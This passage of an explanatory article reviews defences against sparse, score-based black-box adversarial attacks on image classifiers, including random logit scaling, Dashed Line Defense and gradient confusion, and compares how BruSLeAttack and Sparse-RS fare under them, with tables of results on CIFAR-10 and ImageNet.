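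| 0.08% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 82.2% | 72.6% |
| 0.12% | 7.6% | 2.6% | 73.6% | 61.0% |
| 0.16% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| 0.2% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 56.8% | 42.6% |

When the attacks could change 0.2% of the pixels, or 100 pixels, the noise protected about half the images from Sparse-RS and about two fifths from BruSLeAttack. BruSLeAttack's lead grew from 3.6 points without noise to 14.2 with it. This doesn't prove that its methods help more under noise, because without noise both attacks had already brought accuracy close to zero, leaving little room for a difference. At 0.04%, where there was more room, noise reduced the lead from 9.6 to 5.8 points.

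### Scaling the scores at random

*Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) describes a defence that changes the scores but not the predicted class. At each query, it multiplies the network's logits, the raw outputs from which the scores are computed, by a new random number. The earlier cat photograph has a margin of 0.35, which becomes 0.17 with a multiplier of 0.5, 0.67 with a multiplier of 2, and 0.97 with a multiplier of 5.

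If the multiplier is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 10, about one query in 19 returns a margin lower than the true one. A greedy attack tends to keep an image that happened to get a low multiplier. A later image then looks worse unless it also gets a low multiplier or is much closer to the decision boundary.

The researchers tested the defence against BruSLeAttack with a limit of 10,000 queries, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. The table gives BruSLeAttack's success rates.

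| Defence | CIFAR-10, k = 10 | CIFAR-10, k = 30 | ImageNet, k = 100 | ImageNet, k = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on the image, weaker | 98.4% | 100% | 79.9% | 97.5% |
| Noise on the image, stronger | 96.9% | 99.9% | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Noise on the logits | 89.0% | 98.3% | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Noise inside the network | 87.1% | 97.5% | 70.7% | 88.6% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 83.1% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 73.4% |
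| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 54.1% | 79.4% | 37.3% | 60.8% |

Random scaling was the strongest defence in every column. On ImageNet with k = 100, successful attacks took an average of 113 queries under the wider scaling, compared with 425 without a defence. This fits the idea that distorted scores block long searches, but the average excludes failed attacks, so it also falls when attacks on hard images fail.

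Noise on the image hardly affected BruSLeAttack on CIFAR-10. One changed pixel is a larger part of a small image, so its effect may stand out more from the noise.

### Distortions that repeat

Some defences always return the same false scores for the same image, so repeating a query provides no new information. *Dashed Line Defense* divides the range of possible margins into intervals. Within each interval, a fall in the true margin sometimes lowers the reported margin and sometimes raises it.

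With the paper's settings, the attacker sees a true margin of 9.9 as 10.5 (these margins come from logits, so they can exceed 1). If a swap lowers the true margin to 9.3, the attacker sees 6.8 and accepts it. True margins of 8.7 and 8.4 would then appear as 9.7 and 7.1, so a greedy attack would reject both, even though they are improvements. But it would accept a step back to a true margin of 11, which would appear as 6.3. To make progress from 9.3, the attack has to bring the true margin below 6 in one step.

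The researchers tested this only against Square Attack, which doesn't limit how many pixels it changes. With 2,500 queries, the attack reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet networks to between 1.6% and 15.1% without the defence, and to between 72.3% and 91.0% with it. When they varied the attack's acceptance rule, the lowest accuracy with the defence was 60.9%, so greedy acceptance is a weakness when scores are distorted. It is a large advantage when scores are accurate. On an undefended WideResNet-50, it reduced accuracy to 1.6%, compared with 36.4% for a version that sometimes kept worse images.

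*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that tailors its distortion of the scores to each image, so that the reported margin falls fastest in a different direction from the true margin. The defence cut BruSLeAttack's success rate on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries from 79.8% to 38.6%. Random scaling cut the success rate to 51.8%, and adding noise to the image didn't reduce it.

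Javeri and colleagues prove that the probability that a random small step leads to a wrong decision is at least the angle between the two directions divided by 180°, minus a correction. They measured average angles of about 25° to 28° during attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, which gives a bound of about one wrong decision in seven before the correction. The correction grows with the step size, and an attack that sets pixels to extreme colours takes very large steps, so the proof may guarantee nothing for pixel-limited attacks. In practice, the defence does work against one such attack, BruSLeAttack.

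Random scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all keep the predicted class the same, so they have little or no effect on label-only attacks.

### Can the attacker still trust a record?

Noise makes each entry in a record much weaker evidence. Suppose 5% of the untested pixels are helpful, each lowering the margin by 0.03, and the others have no effect. If the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the attack compares two single readings, a useless pixel appears to help half the time. One apparent success then raises the chance that a pixel is helpful from 5% to only 6.5%, and one failure lowers it to only 3.4%. However, BruSLeAttack cuts the weight of an unseen pixel to about a hundredth after one failure.

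False failures probably do little harm on ImageNet, because many other pixels remain to try, but false successes do more. In the example with pixels A to D, most attempts to drop pixel A would fail against the false reading of 0.26. BruSLeAttack would count each failure in A's favour, so the attack would become less likely to drop this harmful pixel. A repeated distortion could make its record of pixels even less accurate, because later readings wouldn't correct the error.

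Even so, BruSLeAttack stayed ahead of Sparse-RS in Vo and colleagues' noise test. The reason may be its dissimilarity map rather than its record. Noise can't corrupt the map, because the map doesn't depend on the scores. Larger colour changes may also have larger effects, which are easier to detect under noise.

None of these studies removed BruSLeAttack's record and then tested it against a defence. The tests of random scaling and gradient confusion also left out Sparse-RS, so they can't show whether these defences weaken an attack more when it keeps a record. RLGPA comes closest to isolating the value of a record, but its labels had no added noise, and the version without a record ordered its tests by the size of each change instead of at random.
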